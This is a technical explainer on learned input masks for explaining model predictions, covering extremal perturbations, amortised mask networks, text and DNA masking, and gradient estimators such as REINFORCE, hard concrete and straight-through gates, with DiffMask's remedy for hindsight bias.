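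Fong and colleagues argue that a single extremal mask describes a whole family of masks, because every smaller one must fall short of the target score. That follows only if the search has found the best mask at each area, and gradient descent may settle on a local optimum instead. The search also tries only six areas, spaced far apart, so a photograph that needs 11% is assigned 20%. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the chosen size, which is good evidence that the areas are at least in a sensible order. But showing more of an image can lower the score, as in a picture of a porcupine where the best 15% scored higher than the full photograph.

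Extremal perturbations had mixed results on the pointing game, a standard test that checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the named object. With the VGG16 classifier on the PASCAL VOC images, they hit the object 88.0% of the time, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines gradients with a late layer's activations. With ResNet-50 on the same images, Grad-CAM led by 90.4% to 88.9%, and it also led for both classifiers on the larger COCO dataset. The better reason to fix the mask's area is that doing so gives the result a definite meaning.

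### A network that outputs the mask

Running three hundred or more gradient steps per photograph is slow. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, were the first to train a network to output such masks, an early case of amortisation. Once trained, the network processed more than a hundred images a second on a standard graphics card.

They wanted one region that works for both preservation and deletion, because each alone can mislead. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region was part of one seal's face with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident in "seal" from that fragment, though Dabkowski and Gal thought that a person would struggle to recognise it. The region needed to destroy the prediction was much larger, since it had to cover every seal. Their loss has four terms:

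λ₁·(total variation) + λ₂·(average mask entry) − log f_c(region kept) + λ₃·f_c(region hidden)^λ₄

The third term falls as the kept region becomes sufficient to identify the class, and the fourth falls as the rest of the image loses evidence for it. They set λ₃ to 5 and λ₄ to 0.3 for ImageNet. The small exponent keeps the penalty large even when little evidence is left. For example, a remaining probability of 0.01 still adds 5 × 0.01^0.3, or about 1.26, to the loss.

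The network takes an image and a class, and it could easily ignore the class and always mask the most prominent object. To prevent this, Dabkowski and Gal gave it a false class 30% of the time and then applied only the area penalty, so that the correct output was an empty mask. They also chose the replacement at random, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network could not tailor its masks to one kind of replacement.

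Amortisation may also help prevent artefacts. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. They argue that such a pattern can easily arise when a mask is fitted to one image, but is harder for a network to learn across 250,000 training images. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that amortised masks will be free of artefacts.

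They tested the masks by drawing a box around the highlighted region and comparing it with a human-drawn box. The network trained on ResNet-50 failed on 36.7% of ImageNet images, though it had seen no boxes in training. For comparison, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) reports that a mask that kept the entire picture failed on only 50.9% of held-out ImageNet images, because the labelled object often fills much of the frame.

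Phang and colleagues also compared objectives for mask networks while holding the rest of the setup constant. With a fixed ResNet-50, the best single objective gave an error of 39.7%. Combining preservation with a deletion term that makes the classifier as uncertain as possible reduced the error to 35.7%. Training classifiers on masked images alongside the mask network gave the lowest error, 33.4%. However, Phang and colleagues say that the resulting masks may be inadequate for explaining one particular classifier, because the mask network is trained to find anything that any classifier might use.

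### Cutting the mask at a threshold

Drawing a box or underlining words requires a yes-or-no decision for each feature, so a continuous mask needs a threshold. Dabkowski and Gal used 0.5, and Phang and colleagues used the average value of each mask. Fong and Vedaldi tuned the threshold on separate images and found that 0.10 worked best for one way of drawing boxes. The loss does not include the threshold. The optimisation fits only the fractional mask, so the model's response to the thresholded input is unknown until someone runs it.

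Gradient descent optimises the continuous mask, so thresholding it afterwards can change the output a lot. In the two-feature model, the mask (0.25, 0.8) gives an output of 1. Thresholding it at 0.5 gives (0, 1), and the output drops to 0.1. The explanation then consists of only the second feature, which supports almost none of the prediction.

Published pictures can also differ from what the network received. Fong and colleagues black out the hidden regions in their illustrations for clarity, but the network received a blurred version of those regions.

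Rounding image masks to 0 or 1 may often do little damage. Phang and colleagues found that most of their mask networks already produced values close to 0 or 1. Fong and Vedaldi smoothed and thresholded their deletion masks, then applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images, replacing the deleted regions with the original blur, flat colour or noise. The class probability fell quickly as the threshold rose with all three replacements, though part of that fall is unavoidable because a higher threshold deletes more of the image. Deletion masks are also easier to round than preservation masks, because rounding a half-hidden pixel down to 0 deletes it more thoroughly, while in a preservation mask it can remove something the prediction needs.

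### Half a word

A half-blurred photograph still looks something like a photograph, but a vector halfway between the one for "funny" and a blank usually corresponds to no word. Continuous masks for text therefore need some way to handle partially masked tokens (tokens are the word pieces on which language models operate).

In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) fit a mask to each text by gradient descent. Their method, MaRC, mixes each word's vector with the vector of the padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length. All tokens in a word share one mask value. The loss combines preservation and deletion, as Dabkowski and Gal's does, and adds a penalty on the squared average of the mask.

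MaRC favours runs of neighbouring words over scattered ones. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and it contributes wᵢ · exp(−d²/σᵢ) to a word at distance d. A word's mask value is the sigmoid of the sum of the contributions it receives, including its own. The weights start at 1.2 and the widths at 2, so a word initially receives 1.2 from itself, 0.73 from each neighbour and 0.16 from each word two places away. Including more distant words, the sum is about 3.0 in the middle of a text, which gives a starting mask value of about 0.95. A further term rewards large widths, but the mask can still have a sharp boundary where the model's output requires one.

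At each step, MaRC adds Gaussian noise to the mixed vectors and sets 5% of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random, to discourage solutions that depend on exact fractions. Most words are still partly masked at each step, so the noise makes the mask less brittle without training it on whole words. MaRC uses padding as the blank, and Brinner and Zarrieß argue that the model learns to treat padding as uninformative because it appears whatever the text says. This may not hold when MaRC places padding between words, since it normally appears at the end of a text.

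Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified the rating. The classifier was BERT, an early transformer language model, and was 96.5% accurate. MaRC matched the human markings more closely than the six other methods they tried, with a word-level F1 score of 0.473 against 0.436 for the runners-up. On whole passages it scored 0.163 against 0.125 for the next best method, so it still missed most of the passages people had chosen.

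Brinner and Zarrieß also measured faithfulness by replacing whole words with padding, in order of their mask values. Keeping only the top-ranked words lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.028 on average, and removing them lowered it by 0.518. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and averages the changes, did better on both tests, with drops of −0.015 (a slight rise) and 0.728. Because the tests use whole words, they are evidence that the fractional mask values rank the words usefully. Leaving out the noise made both results slightly worse, at 0.034 and 0.487. Leaving out the deletion term did more harm, reducing the drop from removing the top-ranked words to 0.304.

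The yes-or-no rationales reflect the model less directly. To decide how many words to highlight, Brinner and Zarrieß fitted a regression to the amount of text people had marked in other reviews. They also chose the method's settings by how coherent the explanations looked. Both choices make the highlighted passages more readable, but neither uses the classifier's response to those passages. Computing one explanation takes two to three minutes.

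Another method changes the length of each token's embedding but not its direction. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict one mask value per token and multiply the embedding by it. They argue that a shortened vector for "apple" still means apple but has less influence. Whether its influence falls depends on the later layers, since a normalisation layer can restore most of the lost length. Their classifier averages its outputs over all positions, and masking only the embeddings did not make it treat a fully masked sequence as blank. They therefore apply the mask again just before the averaging, where a value of 0.25 cuts a token's contribution to a quarter.

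Berman and colleagues ran the experiment on DNA and leave ordinary text to future work, although their title refers to reading. The classifier, a version of the Nucleotide Transformer with 50 million parameters, assigns a stretch of 1,500 DNA letters to one of 4 superkingdoms, one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. Each token covers six letters. The mask network took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train and then produced masks for 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence at each of the three levels, which comes to about a month per level for the same set.

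Unusually, Berman and colleagues also report what happens when they round the masks to 0 or 1. The figures are balanced accuracies, which count every category equally:

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Fractional mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Kept stretches, classified separately | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |
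| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

With the fractional masks, the classifier performs almost as well as on the full sequence. Rounding the mask values lowers performance by 22 points at the superkingdom level and 43 at the phylum level, even though about two-thirds of the values are above 0.5 and round up to 1. The most likely cause is that tokens that look hidden still leak information to the classifier before rounding, since the average mask value is 0.73 and the low values do not quite reach zero.

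The rows of zeros might also have confused a classifier that had never seen them. Berman and colleagues tested for this by classifying each kept stretch separately, without the zeros. Accuracy was slightly lower still, which suggests that the zeros were not the main problem, although short stretches also lose their context.

The rounded masks pick out the more useful parts of a sequence, beating their inverses by 32 points at the superkingdom level and 36 at the genus level. This gives them some support as a ranking of regions. But the near-perfect accuracy came from the fractional masks, not the rounded ones a biologist would see as highlighted letters.

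## Sampled masks and gradients through sampling

With sampling, the loss is computed on all-or-nothing masks, unlike in the training of the DNA masks, which used only fractional values. Each feature gets a random switch, usually called a gate, that is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise.

### Averaging over masks

Take a single gate, and let ℓ(1) be the loss when it keeps the feature and ℓ(0) the loss when it hides it. The expected loss is

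πℓ(1) + (1−π)ℓ(0)

This is linear in π with slope ℓ(1) − ℓ(0), however abruptly the loss changes between the two masks. If ℓ(1) = 10 and ℓ(0) = 11, the slope is −1, so gradient descent raises π.

With many independent gates, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the keep-probability πᵢ is the average loss with feature i kept minus the average loss with it hidden, where both averages are over random draws of the other gates. With an L0 penalty of weight λ, gradient descent raises πᵢ when keeping feature i lowers the rest of the loss by more than λ on average.

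A perfect optimiser of the expected loss would find the same minimum as an exhaustive search over masks. The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses of individual masks, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best mask, and it equals that loss when the best mask has probability 1.

Gradient descent may not find the best mask. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when both of its features are present, the loss is 1 minus the output, and the penalty λ is 0.2 per kept feature. The loss plus penalty is 0.4 if both features are kept and 1 if both are hidden. But if both keep-probabilities start at 0.1, keeping one feature lowers the average loss by only 0.1, which is less than the penalty, so gradient descent pushes both probabilities toward 0. Starting with high keep-probabilities avoids this problem.

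### REINFORCE

Computing the averages exactly would mean running all 2ⁿ masks, so training has to estimate the slope from a few draws. REINFORCE, an estimator from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992, rewrites the slope as an average:

d/dπ Σ p(z)·ℓ(z) = Σ p(z)·ℓ(z)·(d log p(z)/dπ)

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing z, and the two sides are equal because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. To estimate the slope, one draws z, measures the loss and multiplies it by d log p(z)/dπ. For one gate this factor is 1/π when z = 1 and −1/(1−π) when z = 0.

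At π = 0.5 with the losses above, a draw of 1 gives an estimate of 10 × 2 = 20 and a draw of 0 gives 11 × (−2) = −22. Their average is −1, the true slope, but both estimates are far from it. Their standard deviation is 21, so even the average of 441 draws would have a typical error as large as the slope.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss reduces the noise without changing the average, because the factor d log p(z)/dπ averages to zero. With a baseline of 10.5, a draw of 1 gives (10 − 10.5) × 2 = −1 and a draw of 0 gives (11 − 10.5) × (−2) = −1, so every draw gives exactly the right slope.

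Noise in the gradient estimates is harder to remove in real models with many gates. The perfect baseline for one gate depends on both ℓ(1) and ℓ(0), which already give the slope. Each gate's estimate also uses the loss of the whole mask, which varies with all the other gates. Suppose each of 25 words lowers the loss by 1 when kept, and every gate has π = 0.5. Even with the average loss as the baseline, the estimate for one gate is its true slope of −1 plus noise from the other 24 gates. This noise has a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9. For a 120-word review, the standard deviation is about 10.9.

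A separate baseline for each gate could remove this noise, but it would have to predict how the other gates affect the loss. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, note that such corrections need either auxiliary models or several evaluations of the network. One version that takes little compute draws several masks and uses the average loss of the others as the baseline for each. This removes the part of the loss that all the masks share but leaves the noise from the other gates.

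REINFORCE has two advantages over the alternatives. It needs only the value of the loss, so it works even when the model's gradients are unavailable. It also uses only binary masks, and its gradient estimates are unbiased for the objective those masks define.

### Building a hard concrete gate

If the model is differentiable, a single backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every mask entry. In the 25-word example, the slope for each word is −1 regardless of the other gates' values, so the other gates add no noise to it. Training with these slopes also requires knowing how each sampled mask entry changes as its distribution changes.

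The solution is to draw the randomness first and then compute the mask entry from it with a differentiable formula. Louizos and colleagues did this with the hard concrete distribution, which they designed for removing weights from networks during training. De Cao and colleagues adopted it for the inputs and hidden states of a finished model. The gate starts from u, a uniform random number between 0 and 1:

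L = log u − log(1−u)

s = σ((L + γ)/τ)

z = min(1, max(0, s·(r−l) + l))

The first line turns u into logistic noise L, which is symmetric around 0. The location γ is the trainable parameter, and raising it makes larger values of z more likely. If the gate were 1 whenever L + γ is positive and 0 otherwise, it would be 1 with probability σ(γ), where σ is the sigmoid function. This binary gate would have the same flat step that stops gradient descent.

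The second line replaces the step with a ramp. The temperature τ sets how steep the ramp is, and s is a draw from the Concrete distribution. At a low temperature, most draws are close to 0 or 1, but none is exactly 0 or 1. Logistic noise is the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution (*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, 2025), which is where the name Gumbel-softmax comes from.

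The last line stretches s from the interval (0, 1) to a wider interval (l, r), with l below 0, and then clips the result to [0, 1], so draws that land below 0 become exactly 0. Louizos and colleagues used τ = 2/3, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1. DiffMask uses τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1, so its gates can equal 0 but not 1. De Cao and colleagues chose this because they only care whether a gate is zero or non-zero.

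Three draws with DiffMask's settings and γ = 0.5 come out like this:

| u | L | (L + γ)/τ | s | After stretching | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 4.53 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 0.35 | −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −4.43 | 0.012 | −0.186 | 0 |

With u fixed, raising γ by 0.01 raises z by 0.0006 in the first row, by about 0.014 in the second and not at all in the third. The gradient for γ is the rate at which z changes with γ, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to z. Most of the information about the model's output therefore comes from draws on the ramp, where the feature is partly visible.

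The stretch in the third line follows Louizos and colleagues. DiffMask's appendix gives it as s·(l−r) + r, with the end points swapped. That formula would turn a large s into a zero, so raising γ would hide the feature more often. This is probably a slip, because according to the same appendix a positive location pushes the gate towards 1.

### A penalty that gradient descent can use

A hard concrete gate is non-zero when s·(r−l) + l is above 0, which means that s is above −l/(r−l). Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

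(L + γ)/τ > log(−l/r)

or L > τ·log(−l/r) − γ. Logistic noise exceeds any number t with probability σ(−t), so

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(γ − τ·log(−l/r))

This is the gate's keep-probability. With DiffMask's settings, it is σ(γ + 0.32), or 0.69 at γ = 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to σ(γ), the keep-probability of the binary gate.

The expected L0 penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all features. It is a smooth function of the locations, and its gradient can be computed without sampling. This matters most for gates that are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, because their samples carry almost no gradient from the model's output, while the penalty still provides one.

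This penalty doesn't work with the plain Concrete distribution, because its draws are never exactly 0 and the expected number of non-zero entries is therefore always n, whatever the locations are. Methods that use this distribution need another penalty, such as the sum of the mask entries or of σ(γ). A penalty on the entries brings back the shrinkage seen with continuous masks.

De Cao and colleagues initialize the bias that feeds into γ at 5, which gives a keep-probability of about 0.995 when the rest of the network contributes nothing. They call this initialization fundamental for good convergence, because an untrained DiffMask has not yet learned what to hide. It also helps avoid the failure in the two-feature example, where both gates closed before either proved useful.

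Training produces a distribution over masks, from which a single mask must still be derived. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise after training and set each gate to σ(γ)·(r−l) + l, clipped to between 0 and 1. With their settings, a gate that was 0 in 60% of training draws gets a value of 0.04. That is small for a network weight, but as a mask entry it could still leak the whole feature. DiffMask instead reports the probability of keeping a feature as that feature's score.

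Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, drew attention to this gap between training and the final network when they tested hard concrete gates on weights at a much larger scale than the original experiments. The gates worked well on a translation Transformer. On the image classifier ResNet-50, however, hundreds of runs gave either full accuracy with no weights removed, or sparse networks that did little better than guessing. This failure may not carry over to input masks, because those networks were still learning their weights, whereas a finished model's weights are fixed. It is still a good reason to test the final mask on the model.

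### Unbiased, but for a different objective

De Cao and colleagues write that the hard concrete distribution lets them estimate gradients without REINFORCE and "without introducing biases". This is correct for the objective they train. For any fixed u, the mask entry changes continuously with γ, so for an ordinary differentiable loss the average of the sampled gradients is the gradient of the average loss. But the average loss includes masks with fractional entries, which the original erasure objective does not allow.

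How often draws are fractional depends on the settings. With DiffMask's settings and γ = 0, about 42% of draws are exactly 0, 38% are above 0.9 and 20% fall between 0 and 0.9. With the settings of Louizos and colleagues, two-thirds of draws at γ = 0 are fractional.

The two versions of the OR model, z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂² − z₁z₂², give the same output when the gates are binary but can differ when they are fractional. Binary gates with keep-probabilities of 0.5 give an average output of 0.75 for both. Hard concrete gates with γ = 0 and the settings of Louizos and colleagues give 0.75 for the first formula and about 0.70 for the second. This gap comes from how the model responds to partly masked features, so more sampling would not close it.

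Lowering the temperature makes fractional mask values rarer and brings the relaxed objective closer to the binary one, but it also steepens the ramp, so fewer draws carry a gradient and those gradients are larger. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the same trade-off for the Gumbel-softmax version of the straight-through estimator, where a low temperature gives low bias and high variance. Relaxing one gate makes its own gradient less noisy but biases the gradients of all the others, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains for neurons. In a masked sentence, for example, the measured value of "warm" depends on whether "funny" is fully or only partly masked.

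### Straight-through gates

A straight-through gate shows the model an all-or-nothing mask but computes the gradient as if the mask were soft. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which uses such gates to select attention heads, gives the usual formula:

m = hard(s) + s − stopgrad(s)

Here, s is a soft score between 0 and 1, and hard(s) is its rounded or selected value. The function stopgrad leaves a number unchanged but makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant. If s is 0.7 and the feature is selected, the model receives 1 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1, but the gradient passes through the middle term as if the model had received s.

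This gets rid of fractional inputs, but the gradient is now biased. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) gives the reason: the backward pass differentiates a computation that the forward pass did not run. For one sampled gate, the straight-through estimate averages

π·ℓ′(1) + (1−π)·ℓ′(0)

where ℓ′ is the local slope of the loss at each end. The correct answer is ℓ(1) − ℓ(0), the difference between the ends. The two agree when the loss is linear in the mask entry, and in general they do not.

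The one-feature model with output min(1, 4z) shows the error in the straight-through estimate. If the loss is 1 minus the output, its local slope is −4 at z = 0 and 0 at z = 1, where the output has levelled off. The correct slope of the expected loss with respect to π is −1. Adding an L0 penalty with λ = 0.5 makes the total slope −0.5 for every π, so π should rise to 1. The straight-through estimate instead averages −4(1−π) + 0.5, which reaches zero at π = 0.875, so training stalls at a value that depends on λ. A hard concrete gate with DiffMask's settings would keep opening in this example.

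Ordinary gradients have the same saturation problem. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) derive the connection in *Matryoshka attribution* for the simplest straight-through estimator, which treats the selection step as the identity function. The gradient for each score is then exactly input-times-gradient, an old attribution method that multiplies the local slope by the difference between a feature and its replacement. Over many steps, the learned scores add up these attributions under different masks. Varying the masks helps because a feature that looks useless when everything is visible may have a steep slope once its substitutes are hidden.

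ReinMax, a better approximation that Wang and Bui set out to improve, averages the local slopes at the two ends with equal weight. For one gate, this is exact whenever the loss is quadratic in the mask entry. In the saturating example, it gives −2 instead of −1, so the size is wrong but the sign is right for every π. ReinMax's gradients are also noisier than the straight-through estimator's, with a standard deviation of 7.4 against 2.7 in one of Wang and Bui's experiments on a small generative model.

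The main choices differ in what the model sees during training and in which objective they follow:

| Gate or estimator | Masks the model receives | Objective with an unbiased gradient |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Only 0 and 1 | The binary objective |
| Plain Concrete | Fractions, never exactly 0 | A relaxed objective |
| Hard concrete | Fractions and exact zeros | A relaxed objective with a trainable L0 penalty |
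| Straight-through | Only 0 and 1 | None in general |

REBAR, which Wang and Bui describe, combines the methods in the first two rows. It runs REINFORCE on the binary mask and uses a Concrete version of the same draw to cancel much of the noise. A correction term removes the bias this would otherwise add. Each step needs extra evaluations of the model on relaxed masks.

### Against exact search

Unbiased gradients are of little use if they are too noisy, so experiments are needed to show which estimator finds better masks. De Cao and colleagues tested this in their comparison with exact search, using a GRU classifier (a small recurrent network) and sentences of up to 25 words. They fitted the gates separately for each sentence, so the results reflect the optimisation and not a mask network's ability to generalise. REINFORCE used a moving average of recent losses as its baseline.

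| Measure | Hard concrete | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81.26% | 74.69% |
| Recall | 85.89% | 80.82% |
| F1 | 80.75% | 73.57% |
| Sentences solved optimally | 32.67% | 8.83% |

F1 combines precision, the share of kept words that are in the exact solution, with recall, the share of the exact solution that the method kept. (The paper's running text gives REINFORCE's F1 as 75%.) The two methods kept similar numbers of words, so keeping more words does not explain the higher F1 of hard concrete gates. They came closer to the exact solution despite optimising the wrong objective, which suggests that on this problem the noise in REINFORCE did more harm than the bias from fractional masks.

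The result provides little evidence about how REINFORCE would perform with a stronger baseline or more draws per step. The fitted mask was also not optimal for two-thirds of the sentences, in a test on a small network and short inputs. An F1 of 81% means that a typical mask shares most of its words with the exact solution, but anyone who needs the smallest set can't assume that the fitted mask is that set.

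### Comparisons since then

Later work has not settled on one estimator. *RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) compared a sigmoid mask with a Gumbel-softmax mask for explaining predictions about nodes in a graph. On one synthetic dataset, the Gumbel-softmax mask recovered the true structure slightly better, with an AUC of 0.587 against 0.547, but both scores were close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

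Much of the recent work on learned masks hides internal components of language models instead of words, to find a circuit, a small set of components that is enough for a task. The optimisation problem is the same. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) still uses hard concrete gates. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) mix activations with Gaussian noise and threshold the learned weights afterwards, so their final circuit is a rounded version of what they optimised. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses binary masks in the forward pass and a sigmoid's gradient in the backward pass, and acknowledges that this gradient is biased. Its learned masks still gave much smaller circuits than ranking components by attribution scores, at every level of task loss tested.

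The same forward pass can be paired with different rules for sending gradients back. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) compares three such rules for a layer that keeps its k largest values. One sends a gradient only to the selected values, another spreads it over all values with a softmax, and the third concentrates it near the boundary between selected and unselected values. If an unselected feature receives no gradient, training cannot bring it back into the selection. Someone reproducing a "straight-through" mask therefore needs to know which gradient rule it uses.

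*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves that the Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator remains biased even when the probabilities are concentrated on one option. The saturating gate has the same problem without Gumbel noise. As π approaches 1, the estimated slope of the loss goes to 0 while the true slope stays at −1.

Arora and colleagues train on fractional masks instead of sampling individual gates. At each step, they choose a random total for the mask entries and distribute it over the components using a shifted sigmoid of the learned scores. At test time, they use hard masks that keep the top-ranked components as the circuit. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well such circuits reproduce a model's behaviour, the method significantly outperformed both mask-learning baselines, one with hard concrete gates and one with a sigmoid whose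 temperature falls during training. It scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

This is strong evidence that fractional training can produce a ranking that holds up under hard masking, which the DNA masks did only in part. It is weaker evidence about gradient estimators, because Arora and colleagues changed the estimator, the sparsity penalty and the range of mask sizes together, and the hard concrete baseline had to learn a separate mask for each level of sparsity. Their test also replaces hidden components with activations from a real contrasting prompt, and mixing in those activations may disrupt the model less than half replacing a word with a blank would.

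## Masks predicted from a model's hidden states

The smallest set of inputs that preserves a prediction may not explain it, even if the search for that set is perfect. De Cao and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because a model can use an input to reach its answer even if dropping that input wouldn't change the answer. They call this hindsight bias, and they designed DiffMask to reduce it.

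### Why one 8 is too few

Their example is a network that decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1 has three 8s and two 1s, so the answer is yes. If the replacement value counts as neither digit, exact erasure keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives yes. But the network could only reach that answer by counting all five 8s and 1s. When the answer is no, erasure keeps nothing, because an empty sequence also gives no.

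DiffMask restricts what the mask may depend on. For each input, a small network called a probe decides whether to keep it, and the probe sees only what the model has computed up to a certain layer. Before the digit network starts counting, the state at each position describes that position's digit and nothing else in the sequence. A probe at this stage has to treat every 8 alike and every 1 alike. If it hides all the other digits, it has four possible rules:

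| Rule | 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1 (correct answer: yes) | 1, 8, 1, 4 (correct answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 8s and 1s | yes | no |
| Keep only 8s | yes | yes |
| Keep only 1s | no | no |
| Keep nothing | no | no |

Only the first rule preserves both answers. The same probe is used for every sequence and must choose which digits to keep before they have been counted, so it keeps all the digits that the network needs to count.

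This protection weakens with depth. After the network has finished counting, its hidden states may contain the answer, and a probe that reads them could again keep only a single 8. Masks from the upper layers can therefore look much like those from ordinary erasure. De Cao and colleagues would accept this, because by then the model has the information that the other digits no longer matter.

### Votes from each layer

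DiffMask runs the model once on the full input and records the hidden state of every token at every layer. Each layer has its own probe, which sets the location γ of a hard concrete gate for each token. A token's mask at a given layer is the product of the values sampled from its gates at that layer and all the layers below. DiffMask then replaces the masked tokens with a learned vector b and runs the model a second time. Training compares the two outputs and adjusts only the probes and b.

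The paper's main text and appendix describe a probe's inputs differently. In the main text, the mask depends on the whole stack of hidden states, but in the appendix, each vote depends only on the token's own embedding and its hidden state at that layer. Under the appendix's definition, a probe can use information from the rest of the sentence only if the model has already moved it into the token's state.

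Multiplying the votes means that a single 0 hides the token for good. Suppose the first three probes give "funny" keep-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. DiffMask draws the votes independently, so the probability that the word survives all three is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

The score was 0.72 after two votes and is now 0.36. The next vote can leave it unchanged or lower it, but no vote can raise it. A heatmap of DiffMask scores therefore always fades from the bottom of the network to the top, and the fading by itself is not evidence that the model gradually discards words. The useful information is the layer at which each word's score falls. It is also better for an early probe to keep a token when the choice is uncertain, because a later probe can still drop the token but can't restore it.

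Because the votes are multiplied, their initial keep-probabilities also matter. DiffMask's initial bias gives each vote a keep-probability of 0.995, so a token with ten votes has a 95% chance of being kept. If each keep-probability were 0.69, that chance would be about 2%, and training would begin with almost the whole input hidden.

### A limit on the change in output

DiffMask minimises the expected number of non-zero mask entries, subject to a limit m on the divergence D between the two outputs. It enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price on breaking it. The papers write the multiplier as λ, but it will be μ here because λ already stands for the weight of the L0 penalty. The loss is

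E‖z‖₀ + μ·(D − m)

Training minimizes this loss over the probes and the replacement vector and maximizes it over μ, which can't go below 0. Suppose the limit m is 0.1, μ is 20 and the divergence D is 0.3. The second term then adds 20 × 0.2 = 4 to the loss, as much as four kept tokens, and μ rises because D is over the limit. If D later falls below 0.1, the second term turns negative and μ falls, so hiding more tokens can lower the loss.

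Dividing the loss by μ gives the L0 penalty from earlier sections, with λ = 1/μ. With the multiplier, the researcher therefore chooses m instead of λ, and m directly limits how much the output may change. If D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, then m = 0.1 allows a "positive" probability of 0.97 to fall to about 0.83.

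A single multiplier for the whole dataset controls only the average divergence, so some inputs can go well over the limit as long as others stay under it.

### Hiding a state instead of a word

Another version of DiffMask masks hidden states. It runs the model up to some layer, replaces some tokens' states there with a learned vector, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Masking the state of "funny" at layer 8 tests whether the later layers still need anything from that position. The word can still affect the output, because earlier layers may have copied its meaning into the states of other tokens.

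The two versions can disagree about the same word. If attention has already moved the sentiment of "funny" into the token from which BERT makes its prediction, the prediction no longer depends on the state of "funny" at layer 8, but it still depends on the word in the input, where the sentiment came from.

### Digits, reviews and questions

The correct attributions for the digit task are known, so De Cao and colleagues could compare each method's hidden-state attributions with them. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores, each scaled to add up to 1, are identical. DiffMask scored 0.00, and the other methods scored between 0.18 and 0.27. For comparison, spreading the scores evenly over ten positions when only five matter gives 0.22 nats. The result confirms that DiffMask avoids hindsight bias in a case constructed to show it. It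 is harder to determine how often large models face problems like this one, where dropping an input is safe only for someone who has seen the answer.

On sentiment classification with BERT, DiffMask hid 46.3% of the tokens, and the classifier's F1 went from 37.9 to 38.3. The score was already low before masking because of the classifier and the task. F1 compares predictions with the true labels, so it could stay level even if many individual predictions changed. The limit on divergence is a more direct check on whether they changed. De Cao and colleagues also trained DiffMask from five random seeds, and the standard deviation of the attribution scores was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so retraining it would produce much the same heatmap.

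Masks for question answering were far sparser. In the higher layers, DiffMask hid more than 95% of the tokens, and the model kept its prediction more than 90% of the time. If the question and passage total 200 tokens, fewer than ten remain. This figure alone is weak evidence that the remaining tokens explain the answer, because Feng and colleagues had already found that reading-comprehension networks keep their answers on absurdly short questions. Probes on the higher layers are also the most likely to choose tokens using information about the answer, since a state near the output may already mark where the answer is.

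### A replacement vector that learns the answer

DiffMask trains its probes and its replacement vector on a whole dataset, which is a form of amortisation. De Cao and colleagues tested the hidden-state version without amortisation by fitting it to one example at a time. This version masked every hidden state, yet the output stayed the same because the replacement vector, learned for that example alone, supplied the prediction by itself.

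For example, suppose a two-class classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.97 for half of the reviews and 0.03 for the other half. If DiffMask fits a vector b to one positive review, it can search for a b that makes the model output 0.97 when b fills every position. The divergence and the number of kept states are then both 0, which is the lowest possible loss. A vector shared by all the reviews has to produce the same output for every fully masked review of the same length. The best compromise is 0.5, which has a KL divergence of 0.56 nats from each original output. This exceeds a limit of 0.1, so DiffMask has to keep some of the states.

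A vector b fitted to one example does not meet the definition of removal given earlier. For a negative review, the fitting would find a different b, and the output would change from 0.97 to 0.03. Information about the hidden words still reaches the model through b, even though every mask entry is exactly 0.

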